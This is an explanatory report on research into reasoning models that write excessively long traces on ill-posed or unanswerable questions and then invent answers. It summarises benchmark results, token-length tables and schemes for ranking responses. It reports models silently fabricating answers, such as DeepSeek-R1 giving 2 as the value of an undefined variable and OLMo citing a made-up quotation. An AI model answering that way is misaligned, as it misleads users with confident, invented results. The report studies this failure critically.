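# Excessive reasoning by AI models on unanswerable and ill-posed questions

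## What is an ill-posed question, and what is a good response to one?

Excessive reasoning on unanswerable questions is a failure of AI language models that researchers first measured in depth in 2025. It occurs when a user asks a question that has no determinate answer, often because the question leaves out a necessary fact. A person would usually point out the gap, but many recent models write pages of intermediate reasoning, more than they write for a sound question, and then make up an answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the value of *a* without telling it anything about *a*. The model reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

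### Traces, tokens and two kinds of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a thousand tokens are about 750 English words.

Developers build a model in stages, starting with a base model, which only predicts the next token of a text. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on human judgements about which of two responses is better. The result is a non-reasoning model, also called an instruct model, which follows instructions and usually answers straight away. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct are examples.

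A reasoning model has had further training that teaches it to write a long trace before its final answer. The trace typically contains attempts, checks and restarts, with many sentences that begin with "wait" or "alternatively". The final answer is a separate piece of text, so it may leave out a doubt that appears in the trace.

Developers produce reasoning models in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with an answer key, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a rambling trace that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a concise one. In practice, Fan and colleagues note, developers also reward correct formatting, and some have added a bonus for longer reasoning. The method needs problems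 with checkable answers, so it can't handle unanswerable questions without some extra rule.

The other way is distillation, in which a developer trains an instruct model to reproduce traces and answers collected from an existing reasoning model. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct after training on the output of the full DeepSeek-R1. Distillation is useful to researchers because the starting instruct model is public, so they can put the same question to a model before and after it learned to write traces.

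### Six ways a question can fail to have an answer

In the broad sense, an unanswerable question is one to which a model should not give a definite answer. The most complete classification of such questions comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta's AI research laboratory, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should. The researchers reviewed 82 existing datasets and settled on 20, including three they made by removing background information from standard mathematics and science questions. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios. The examples below come from its datasets, and some are shortened.

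| Scenario | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No documented, generally accepted answer exists | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer depends on events after the model's training data end | What is the current audience score of the newest season of *The Rings of Power*? |
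| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying facts lack a necessary detail | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? |

The basketball question doesn't specify which team "we" refers to, and only the user knows. The question about Betty and James is clear enough, but the accompanying passage contains nothing about either student's plans. OLMo 7B, a small open model, answered "Betty" anyway and cited a made-up quotation about her interest in computer science.

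One way to tell these scenarios apart is to ask whether more detail would help. A sentence about Betty's plans would make the question about her answerable, but no added detail would reveal the host of the 2050 Olympics. A question in the stale scenario has a single correct answer, but the model's information is out of date. To find such questions, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 editions of a regularly updated question set and selected those whose answers had changed.

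"Ill-posed" is a narrower label than "unanswerable." An ill-posed question, as stated, does not determine exactly one valid answer. The questions about Betty and the tournament are ill-posed, while the question about the Olympics is well formed but cannot be answered yet. Kirichenko and colleagues treat their six scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and none is specifically for problems whose stated conditions contradict one another.

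*AbstentionBench* also includes answerable questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, and over-abstention means doing so on a question the model could have answered. The benchmark classes every question as either answerable or unanswerable, which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) fairly criticizes. A very hard mathematics problem counts as answerable even when it is far beyond the model's ability, so a model that admits it can't solve the problem is marked down for abstaining. This criticism applies less to questions with missing facts, which a more capable model couldn't answer either.

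### The missing-premise question, defined

Most of the experiments on excessive reasoning use one type of ill-posed question, made by taking a sound problem and deleting a fact from it. Fan and colleagues give this a formal definition. Let *Q* be a question and *P* the set of premises that come with it. Write *P* ⊢ *A* for "the premises in *P* logically entail *A*". Then the set of valid answers is

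F(P, Q) = { A : P ⊢ A, and A is an answer that resolves Q }.

Now remove one premise and call the smaller set *P′*. The pair (*P′*, *Q*) is a missing-premise problem if and only if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of members in the set. In words, the full problem has exactly one valid answer, and the reduced problem does not.

For example, in one of the grade-school problems that Fan and colleagues drew on, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in a week. The premises entail only one total, 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, so F(P, Q) = {540}. If we remove the sprint length, James still runs nine sprints a week, but the total could be 450 metres with 50-metre sprints or 900 with 100-metre sprints.

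Read strictly, the definition makes F empty, even though many answers are possible. F contains only answers that follow from the premises, and neither 450 nor 900 follows from what James is known to do. Removing a premise can never make a new conclusion follow, so F shrinks from one member to none. For a question made this way, "not equal to one" in the formula therefore always means "zero".

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, instead count the values of the unknown that are compatible with the known facts, and classify a question as underspecified when there is more than one. By this definition, James's weekly distance has one possible value in the original version of his problem and an unlimited number in the defective version. Both definitions classify the same version as defective, and the second is perhaps closer to how a person would explain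 the defect.

After the deletion, the remaining premises still imply that the weekly total is nine times the length of one sprint. The formal definition therefore works only if "an answer that resolves *Q*" means a definite number and excludes a formula. This is a technicality for the definition, but it matters a good deal for what a model ought to say to James.

Not every deletion makes a question ill-posed. If the problem mentioned the colour of James's shoes, it would still have exactly one answer without that fact. So Fan and colleagues had people check the altered problems and discard any that could still be solved. The procedure also gives researchers matched pairs, the same problem with and without the crucial fact, so they can attribute a difference in the model's behaviour to the deletion.

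A question can be missing more than one fact. Huang and colleagues define *k* as the smallest number of unknown facts that together would always settle the answer. In their example, a player has to guess an animal knowing only that it can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. To be sure of identifying the animal, the player needs to know whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feet, so *k* is 3. But if the animal is the shark, the question about gills is enough. A good questioner therefore keeps asking until only one answer is left and then stops, rather than fixing the number of questions in advance.

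### Five responses to a question with a hole in it

Early tests recorded little more than whether the model declined to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) sorts the possible replies into five types and gives each a score from 0 to 100. The replies in the middle column are illustrations for the sprint problem, where the length of James's sprints is missing.

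| Type of response | Reply to the sprint problem without the distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | "James runs 900 metres a week." | 0 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming 100-metre sprints, he runs 900 metres a week." | 25 |
| Abstention | "The problem does not give enough information." | 50 |
| Conditional answer | "He runs nine times the length of one sprint." | 75 |
| Request for the missing fact | "How long is each sprint?" | 100 |

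(Tong and colleagues call the first type "silent hallucination" and the last "active elicitation". They use the same ranking as a reward when they train models of their own.)

The top and bottom rankings in the table are easy to accept. Silent invention is the worst response because the user receives a confidently stated number with no sign that the model made up part of it. Asking for the missing fact is the best because no other response can lead to the answer the user wanted.

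A flat refusal ranks between an invented answer and a good response. It is honest and much safer than invention, but it can leave out information the user would have found useful. Kirichenko and colleagues open their paper with a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight. She asks how much to give but doesn't say what the dog weighs. "I don't know" would be true but wouldn't help her. A better reply would tell her to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by five to get the dose in milligrams, or ask what the dog weighs. Because "I don't know" doesn't explain what is missing, she may also conclude that the drug is the problem and look for another source, when she only needed to weigh the dog.

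A conditional answer is less useful when several facts are missing. Tong and colleagues describe a contest of ten problems in which a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia attempts all ten and scores 29, so she must have had seven right, since 7 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 29. In the altered version, correct answers still add points and wrong ones still subtract them, but the amounts are missing. If a correct answer earns *r* points and a wrong one loses *w*, the number of correct answers is (29 + 10*w*) / (*r* + *w*). With 12 points for a correct answer and 1 off for a wrong one, for example, Olivia would have had three right. This conditional answer is correct, but few people would find it useful, and it is simpler to ask for the scoring rule.

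A model should decline to answer when nobody can supply the missing information. A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) sensibly tells a model to ask for clarification when the user can resolve the problem by saying what they meant, without having to know the answer, and to abstain when the question is clear but the model does not know the answer. The basketball fan can name a team, but someone who asks about the 2050 Olympics cannot name the host, so a clarifying question would only waste their time.

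The full ranking is less certain to hold outside puzzles. Tong and colleagues describe their scores as an order of preference and don't claim to have measured the distances between them. They also evaluate a request for information as a single reply, without answering it or testing whether the model would use the answer well. If a program sends a thousand questions to a model overnight and no one is there to respond, a conditional answer is surely worth more than a request. The low score for a stated assumption looks the most open to dispute. An assumed distance is close to worthless in the sprint problem, but when a user requests a long research report, a model that states its reading of the request and carries on may serve the user well, because the user can see the assumption and correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which deals with AI agents that do this sort of research,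 distinguishes three outcomes: the agent asked, the agent stated an assumption and proceeded, or the agent showed no sign of recognising the ambiguity. It therefore treats a stated assumption as a sign that the agent recognised the problem, while Tong and colleagues give it a negative reward.

### Abstention rate and detection rate

These disagreements affect the standard measure, the abstention rate, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the final response abstains. In most studies, another language model judges which responses count as abstaining. Suppose a model replies to the sprint problem with "nine times the length of one sprint". On two of their four question sets, Fan and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to treat a formula with variables as an answer, so this reply would count as a failure to abstain. The judge in *AbstentionBench*, a small Llama model that matched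 human labels 88 per cent of the time, had far looser instructions, which counted an answer as abstention if it had adequate caveats or covered several readings of the question. Tong and colleagues would give the formula 75 points out of 100. An abstention rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to what another would find, even for the same model, and comparisons between models are safest within a single study.

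A second measure, the detection rate, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model notes in its trace that something is missing, whatever its final response. A model can notice the gap and still answer the question. Fan and colleagues posed a problem in which Kyle pays $19.50 for last year's best-selling book and the reader has to find its original price, but the discount is missing. GPT-4o, with no trace, explained that the price depends on the discount and invited the user to supply it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that the price was impossible to determine, then suggested that 25 per cent might be a standard markdown, and finally gave an answer based on an assumption, which counts as a detection but not as an abstention.

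Reasoning models also overthink easy, well-posed questions, and can spend hundreds of tokens adding 2 and 3. This report is about a different failure, in which models write at extra length when a question lacks a fact needed to answer it, and often then invent an answer.

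## How much longer do reasoning models think when a premise is missing?

In April 2025 Fan and colleagues used their matched pairs of questions to show that reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as many tokens when a fact was missing. Two papers from 2026 report much smaller increases, between 7 and 54 per cent. The models had changed by then, but differences in the questions, instructions and length limits probably account for a good part of the gap.

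### Four sets of defective questions

Fan and colleagues built four sets of questions, some with a glaring defect and some with a subtle one. For the simplest set, they used a rule to generate 50 formulas that combine numbers, Latin letters and Greek letters with operations such as addition, sine and square root. Every formula has at least one letter without a value. A typical question is "What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)?"

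The next set starts from SVAMP, 1,000 elementary-school word problems that each have a short story and a question. The researchers shuffled the questions among the stories and hand-picked 300 unanswerable combinations. In one, Paco eats some of his salty cookies and some of his sweet ones, and the question is how many pencils "she" has.

The question about James's sprints comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems that take several steps to solve. Fan and colleagues took problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random and kept 582 questions after the human check. The hardest set comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems. No simple rule identifies which condition to delete from these, so the researchers read through 500 of them, found 58 that were suitable and removed one premise from each. One of these problems describes a school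 of 360 pupils, some of whom take calculus, chemistry, physics or a combination, and asks how many take physics. A reader may have to set up much of the solution before noticing that a number is missing.

Each GSM8K and MATH question has a well-posed original to compare against. The formulas and shuffled stories don't, so their results give the length of the responses but not how much of that length is due to the defect.

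The researchers tested seven reasoning models: OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and s1.1-32B, which academic researchers trained on example traces. They also tested five non-reasoning models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B and Phi-3-medium. (The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, its adjustable values.) Each model received only the question, with no instructions before it and no hint that anything might be wrong. Open models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), while commercial models ran on their default settings.

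Length here includes both the reasoning trace and the final answer. Fan and colleagues counted tokens for each open model with that model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and used the providers' counts for commercial models. Because different models split text differently, length ratios within one model are more reliable than comparisons of raw counts between models. The judge, GPT-4o, received only the last two paragraphs of each response and did not count tokens, so disagreements about what counts as abstaining do not affect the lengths.

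### The paired results

The table gives the average length for the 582 GSM8K questions with a missing premise and for their complete originals. The ratio in the last column is the first number divided by the second.

| Model | Type | Premise missing (tokens) | Sound original (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | Reasoning | 2,302 | 519 | 4.44 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 1,516 | 384 | 3.95 |
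| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 3,246 | 1,226 | 2.65 |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 5,024 | 1,896 (doubtful) | 2.65 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 4,780 | 1,896 | 2.52 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 838 | 348 | 2.41 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 762 | 449 | 1.70 |
| Phi-3-medium | Non-reasoning | 210 | 216 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 202 | 212 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Non-reasoning | 219 | 246 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Non-reasoning | 131 | 148 | 0.89 |
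| Gemini 1.5 | Non-reasoning | 103 | 156 | 0.66 |

Every reasoning model tested wrote more when a premise was missing, while every non-reasoning model wrote slightly less. Removing one number from a primary-school problem lengthened DeepSeek-R1's response by about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words.

On sound problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly six times as much as GPT-4o, with only a slight gain in accuracy. When a premise was missing, it wrote sixteen times as much. Fan and colleagues treat the long responses to sound problems as ordinary overthinking, and use "MiP-Overthinking" (MiP is short for "missing premise") only for the additional tokens that the missing premise causes.

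One entry in the table looks like a misprint. The table gives s1.1 and QwQ the same average length on sound problems in both GSM8K (1,896 tokens) and MATH (5,037 tokens), and two different models are very unlikely to match to the token on both sets. Fan and colleagues write that QwQ used about 1,800 tokens on sound problems, so the figures more likely belong to QwQ and were copied into the s1.1 entry.

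The paragraph counts allow a rough correction, because paragraph length barely changes with the type of question. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58 tokens per paragraph on sound problems and 60 on defective ones, and the distilled Qwen model averaged 41 and 42. On defective problems, s1.1 wrote 79.9 paragraphs of about 63 tokens each. At that length, its 29.0 paragraphs on sound problems would come to roughly 1,820 tokens. The ratio for s1.1 would then be about 2.8 instead of 2.65, so the likely error makes almost no difference to the finding.

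The MATH pairs give lower ratios than the GSM8K pairs but larger absolute increases. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7,268 tokens with a premise missing and 3,200 on the well-posed versions, a ratio of 2.3 and an increase of about 4,100 tokens. The ratio was 2.4 for o3-mini, down from 3.95 on GSM8K, and only 1.1 for o1-mini. Competition problems need long traces even when they are well-posed, so a missing premise lengthens them by a smaller factor. The distilled Qwen model has the highest ratio, 3.0, but its reported length on well-posed problems, 3,246 tokens, is the same as DeepSeek-R1's on GSM8K problems with a missing premise. DeepSeek-R1's figure agrees with its paragraph count, so if one of the two is a copying error, it is probably the distilled model's.

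With only 58 pairs, a few very long responses can also shift an average. That may be why Phi-3-medium, a non-reasoning model, averaged 1,549 tokens on the sound MATH problems and 427 on the defective ones. Fan and colleagues report no measure of spread for response lengths, so readers can't tell how much such responses affected each average.

Even the simplest questions drew very long responses. DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens before it settled on 2 as the value of *a*. Over the 50 formulas, it averaged 4,757 tokens, more than on the defective GSM8K problems. QwQ averaged 7,937, and the distilled Qwen model averaged 12,911, which is more than 9,000 words per formula. GPT-4o averaged 338 tokens.

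How easily a person could spot the defect is a poor predictor of response length. The shuffled stories are as obviously broken as the formulas, yet DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,996 tokens on them, its shortest average for any defective set. Perhaps a story about cookies gives a model a definite mismatch to point to, while a bare letter could stand for anything, so the model can keep trying new interpretations. Fan and colleagues did not test this. The commercial models also gave far shorter responses to the formulas than the open ones did, with o1 averaging 1,123 tokens, fewer than the 1,465 of the non-reasoning Phi-3-medium.

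In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues separately report the same tendency, without the paired design. They observed that models often treat an unreasonable problem as if it were well posed, and either answer it wrongly or overthink and produce verbose self-corrections.

### Smaller increases in 2026

Two teams that tried to fix this behaviour in 2026 measured their models before making any changes, which gives a second look at its size. In May, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. In September, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) reported an average for four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*.

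| Source | Model | Unanswerable (tokens) | Answerable (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,606 | 1,687 | 1.54 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2,839 | 2,659 | 1.07 |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Average of four small models | 1,261 | 1,055 | 1.20 |

These figures still show an increase, though not a dramatic one. But there is only weak evidence that developers largely fixed the problem in a year.

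The DeepSeek model in the table is a smaller relative of the distilled Qwen model that had the highest ratio, 4.44, in Fan and colleagues' GSM8K test. Gu and colleagues found a ratio of 1.54 for the smaller model. The difference in size might explain some of this gap, but the questions are a more likely cause. Gu and colleagues combined Fan and colleagues' questions with four parts of *AbstentionBench*, which cover history, mathematics, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. They averaged separately over all the unanswerable questions and all the answerable ones, most of which were not matched pairs. A difficult science question that has an answer calls for a long trace, which raises the average on the answerable side. The smaller model averaged 1,687 tokens on the answerable questions, while its larger relative used 519 for a sound GSM8K problem.

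Newer models may account for part of the change in the other row from Gu and colleagues. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote almost as much on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so its ratio is close to 1. It still wrote at length when a fact was missing, using 2,839 tokens on unanswerable questions. That is not far below the 3,246 that DeepSeek-R1 used on the defective GSM8K problems, although the two question sets differ. A low ratio can therefore mean that a model writes little on unanswerable questions or that it writes a lot on answerable ones.

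The prompt matters too, at least for the September figures. Tsvilodub and colleagues warned every model that the task might not contain enough information, and told it to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it found this to be so. Fan and colleagues gave no such warning, and neither did Gu and colleagues in the runs shown above. When Gu and colleagues tried a comparable warning in a separate test, both of their models wrote less on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The 20 per cent excess in the last row thus remained despite explicit instructions to avoid it.

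A cap on response length also hides part of the effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues cut off every response at 10,000 new tokens, so a trace that would have run to 30,000 counts as 10,000. The cap lowers the average most for the type of question with more runaway traces, which in the 2025 data was the unanswerable type. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the distilled Qwen model's average on formulas was already above 10,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues capped the models they trained at 8,192 or 16,384 tokens and don't say which limit applied to the untreated ones, while Fan and colleagues mention no cap. Greedy decoding in the 2025 experiment may have added to this, since a model that has begun to repeat itself gets no random variation to break the pattern, whereas Gu and colleagues used some randomness.

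None of the three teams varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement. The obvious test would be to run Fan and colleagues' 582 pairs on current models with no added prompt or length cap. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest, because half of their test used GSM8K-style problems with and without one crucial number, but the lengths they report combine these with unpaired questions from *AbstentionBench*.

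They are more careful than the earlier researchers about statistical uncertainty. For the four small models, the interval around the average is 1,210 to 1,312 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,010 to 1,100 on answerable ones, so the two don't overlap. For a wider group of seven reasoning models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, they estimate an 85 per cent probability that traces are longer on unanswerable questions. This is below the usual 95 per cent threshold, but the calculation used average lengths, so it had few data points. In the non-reasoning versions of these models, they found no credible difference in length between the two types of question. This agrees with the GSM8K table but adds little to it, because the estimated difference of 24 tokens has an interval from −759 to 714.

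### How long people take

Reasoning models can waste effort on a question with a missing fact. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran an exploratory experiment to find out how much effort people spend on such questions. They started from an old idea in psychology, that solving a problem is a search through possible steps. A person who meets a gap during the search might stop there, in which case an unanswerable question should take no longer than its answerable counterpart.

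The researchers selected 24 questions. Half were grade-school mathematics problems and half were common-sense questions from *AbstentionBench*. Six questions in each half were answerable and six were not. The researchers recruited 126 native English speakers through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants. Everyone first saw an example of an answerable and an unanswerable question, then answered six questions and completed an attention check. The researchers dropped anyone who failed any part of the check, which left 83 people and about 500 answers.

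For each question, participants first pressed a button marked "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". They then typed the answer, or an explanation of what was missing, into one text box, and could use a second box for their working. The clock ran from the start of the question until they finished typing. Some questions were worth more points than others, so the researchers could also see whether people tried harder when more was at stake. Points could earn participants up to 20 pence on top of the basic payment of £1.20.

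People were good at telling the two types apart, though better at recognising answerable questions than unanswerable ones, and they spent about the same time on both. The estimated difference was 3 per cent, with an interval from 13 per cent in one direction to 21 per cent in the other. (These percentages are converted from Tsvilodub and colleagues' estimates, which used the logarithm of the time.) Separate analyses of the time before the button press and the time spent typing gave similar results.

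Unlike the models, people took about 14 per cent longer over answerable mathematics problems than over unanswerable ones, although the interval just touches zero. Hard answerable problems took them about 39 per cent longer than unanswerable ones, but when a fact was missing, the difficulty of the original problem made no difference to the time they spent. This is roughly what one would expect if people stopped when they reached the gap.

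People and models also responded differently when the stakes rose. People took about 13 per cent longer over questions worth extra points than over questions with no mention of points. For the models, the researchers replaced the warning prompt with one that described the task as very important and requested detailed reasoning. The models with 4 billion parameters then added more tokens on unanswerable questions (293) than on answerable ones (160). The two conditions were not equivalent, because the participants had a small financial incentive, while the models had only an instruction, which included checking carefully whether a question was well specified.

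Response time is an indirect measure of effort, as Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge, because it includes time spent reading, hesitating, typing and being distracted. They recommend studies in which people think aloud, and present their own as a reference point, without claiming that it shows how human reasoning works. Seconds can't be converted into tokens, so the comparison between people and models rests on whether each group uses more time or tokens on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. It also rests on earlier work they cite, which found that trace lengths and human response times rise and fall together on answerable tasks.

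Unlike most people in ordinary life, the participants also had the advantage of knowing that some questions had no answer. They had seen an example of one and had a button for saying so. This makes them a fair comparison for models warned in the prompt, but the results don't show how long an unwarned person would spend on the question about James's sprints.

The finding that people spent similar amounts of time on both types is also imprecise. With an interval of 13 to 21 per cent either side of zero, the experiment could easily have missed a 20 per cent increase, which is what the four small models showed. For the common-sense questions alone, the interval is so wide that people might have spent anywhere from half to twice as long on one type as on the other. The results are clearer for the mathematics problems, which are also the most like Fan and colleagues' GSM8K pairs. If people had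 spent more than twice as long on problems with a missing number, as DeepSeek-R1 did in 2025, the experiment would have detected it, and there was no sign of this.

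## Do non-reasoning models abstain more readily?

Non-reasoning models usually abstain more often than the reasoning models built from them. In the largest test, from June 2025, the difference averaged 24 percentage points. But OpenAI's o1 abstained about as often as the best non-reasoning models, and in a 2026 experiment with images, most models recognised unanswerable cases better when prompted to reason first.

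Comparing a reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it was trained from is a better test than comparing two unrelated models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for example, also differ in their data, their size and much of their training, so a comparison between them can't settle the question.

### One Qwen model and two descendants

Fan and colleagues tested one non-reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and two reasoning models. One was s1.1-32B, built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the other was a DeepSeek distillation built from a Qwen2.5-32B model. The table shows how often each model abstained on the four sets of defective questions.

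| Question set | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with undefined letters | 44.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| Shuffled stories (SVAMP) | 98.3% | 88.3% | 57.0% |
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 44.0% | 24.6% | 16.0% |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 15.4% | 5.8% | 15.4% |

The GSM8K figures are the most reliable because that set is the largest. Out of 582 problems with a missing number, the instruct model abstained on 256 and s1.1 on 93. The instruct model's higher rate isn't explained by general caution, since it abstained on only 0.5 per cent of the original, well-posed problems.

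The difference is more striking on the shuffled stories, where the instruct model answered only 5 of the 300 and s1.1, which is derived from it, answered 129. The instruct model wrote 128 tokens on average, and s1.1 wrote 3,358.

The other two rows are less clear. On the formulas, the distilled model abstained on 21 questions and the instruct model on 22. On the MATH set, s1.1 and the instruct model each abstained on 8 questions and the distilled model on 3, which is too few to rank them. These counts are based on a set of 52 questions. Fan and colleagues give its size as 58, but their percentages fit 52. For example, 15.4 per cent is 8 out of 52, and no whole number out of 58 rounds to it.

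The DeepSeek pair is also less closely matched than the s1.1 pair. "Qwen2.5-32B" can refer to either a base model or an instruct model, and if DeepSeek started from the base model, then the distilled and instruct models were both trained from it, rather than one from the other.

The non-reasoning models still did not do well. The five that Fan and colleagues tested each answered about half of the defective GSM8K problems, abstaining on between 44.0 and 54.5 per cent.

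### How AbstentionBench works

Fan and colleagues tested only mathematics, while the 20 datasets in Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* cover subjects from biology to moral dilemmas. Each item has a prompt, a label for whether a model should abstain, and usually a reference answer if it shouldn't. No dataset contributes more than 3,500 items.

They built three datasets from GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the mathematics parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. For each suitable problem, they kept the original and made a copy with everything before the final question removed. The problem about James's sprints would become only a question about how many metres "he" runs in a week. This defect is much cruder than a single missing number and should be easier for a model to spot. They also used a fourth dataset, UMWP, whose mathematics word problems other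 researchers had already made unanswerable.

One automatic judge determines whether a response abstains, and another determines whether an answer is correct. The main measure is the abstention rate, which Kirichenko and colleagues call abstention recall. They also checked for over-abstention and found little of it in most models.

The abstention judge is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, using half to tune the judge's instructions and half to test it. The judge was 88 per cent accurate overall. It caught 83 per cent of the real abstentions, and 86 per cent of the responses it labelled as abstentions were real ones. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was similar (89 per cent), so the researchers chose Llama, which was cheaper.

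This check of the judge used 300 responses, all from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the check did not measure how accurately the judge reads reasoning models' final answers. The judge's instructions also include the label for whether abstention is right for the question. This could bias its decisions, though the label is given for both models in a pair. Fan and colleagues found a drop of similar size with a different judge and different questions, which is reassuring.

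### The two matched pairs

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including two matched pairs. The table gives the averages for those four models across the datasets, with GPT-4o and o1 for comparison.

| Model | Type | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Non-reasoning | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 81% | 46% |
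| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Non-reasoning | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 80% | 66% |

The abstention rate fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second, an average of 24 points, which the paper's abstract reports as "24%". Relative to their starting rates, the two models abstained about a third less often, while their accuracy rose by 3 and 5 points respectively.

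On the four mathematics and science datasets, both reasoning models abstained less often than the models they came from, even though their developers train them on these subjects.

The two distilled or trace-trained models abstained about as often as the base versions of Llama 3.1, which only predict text and abstained on 44 per cent (8 billion parameters) and 49 per cent (70 billion). The extra training therefore seems to have undone much of what instruction training had taught about abstaining. But a few non-reasoning models did just as poorly. OLMo 7B abstained on 54 per cent, and an early checkpoint of Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models based on Llama, on 43 per cent. Size made little difference. The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 abstained on 66 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 68 per cent with 405 billion.

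Scores also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Models came close to a perfect score on one set of questions with unknowable answers and close to zero on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers removed the patient's details. Whether a model abstains depends at least as much on the question as on the type of model.

The test may have made the reasoning models less likely to abstain. When a model's reasoning trace ended, the researchers added the heading "Final Answer" before it wrote its reply, a technique the s1 developers use to control when the model stops thinking. The heading may have made the reasoning models more inclined to give an answer, and the non-reasoning models didn't receive it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues gave their models only the question and s1.1 still abstained far less often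 than its parent. But it may have made the drop in abstention look somewhat larger than it would be in ordinary use.

### Does more thinking help?

A drop in abstention from one model to another could come from longer traces or from something else in the training. Kirichenko and colleagues partly separated these explanations by varying the trace limit for a single model, s1.1. On the four mathematics and science datasets, they limited its trace to 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, cut it off if it reached the limit, and made it answer.

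Accuracy on the answerable questions rose with the budget, but abstention stayed about level on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. DeepSeek's distilled Llama followed the same trend. Results were mixed for o1, whose users can choose a level of "reasoning effort" but can't set a token limit. OpenAI doesn't disclose what the effort setting changes.

Only the budget differs between the runs, so the comparison is useful evidence against the idea that a model that fails to abstain just needs more time to find the gap in the question. It doesn't show that long traces always make abstention worse, since on one dataset eight times the budget made no visible difference.

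In their main comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues gave reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens for the trace and another 4,000 for the answer. The trace limit needs checking because it is tight for s1.1, which averaged 5,024 tokens on defective GSM8K problems and 9,322 on defective MATH problems in tests by Fan and colleagues. Many of its traces in the benchmark must have hit the limit. The limit for non-reasoning models had little effect, because 99.8 per cent of their responses were shorter.

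The token limit probably doesn't explain the drop in abstention, although a trace that the researchers cut off might have gone on to conclude that the question has no answer. Raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens did not raise the abstention rate, so a further increase probably wouldn't either. Fan and colleagues, who mention no cap, also found that s1.1 abstained 28 points less often than its parent on GSM8K problems, the same difference as in the capped benchmark. The exact match is a coincidence, since the questions differ. Nobody has rerun the full benchmark with a much higher limit, so the cap could still have changed the size of the drop on some datasets.

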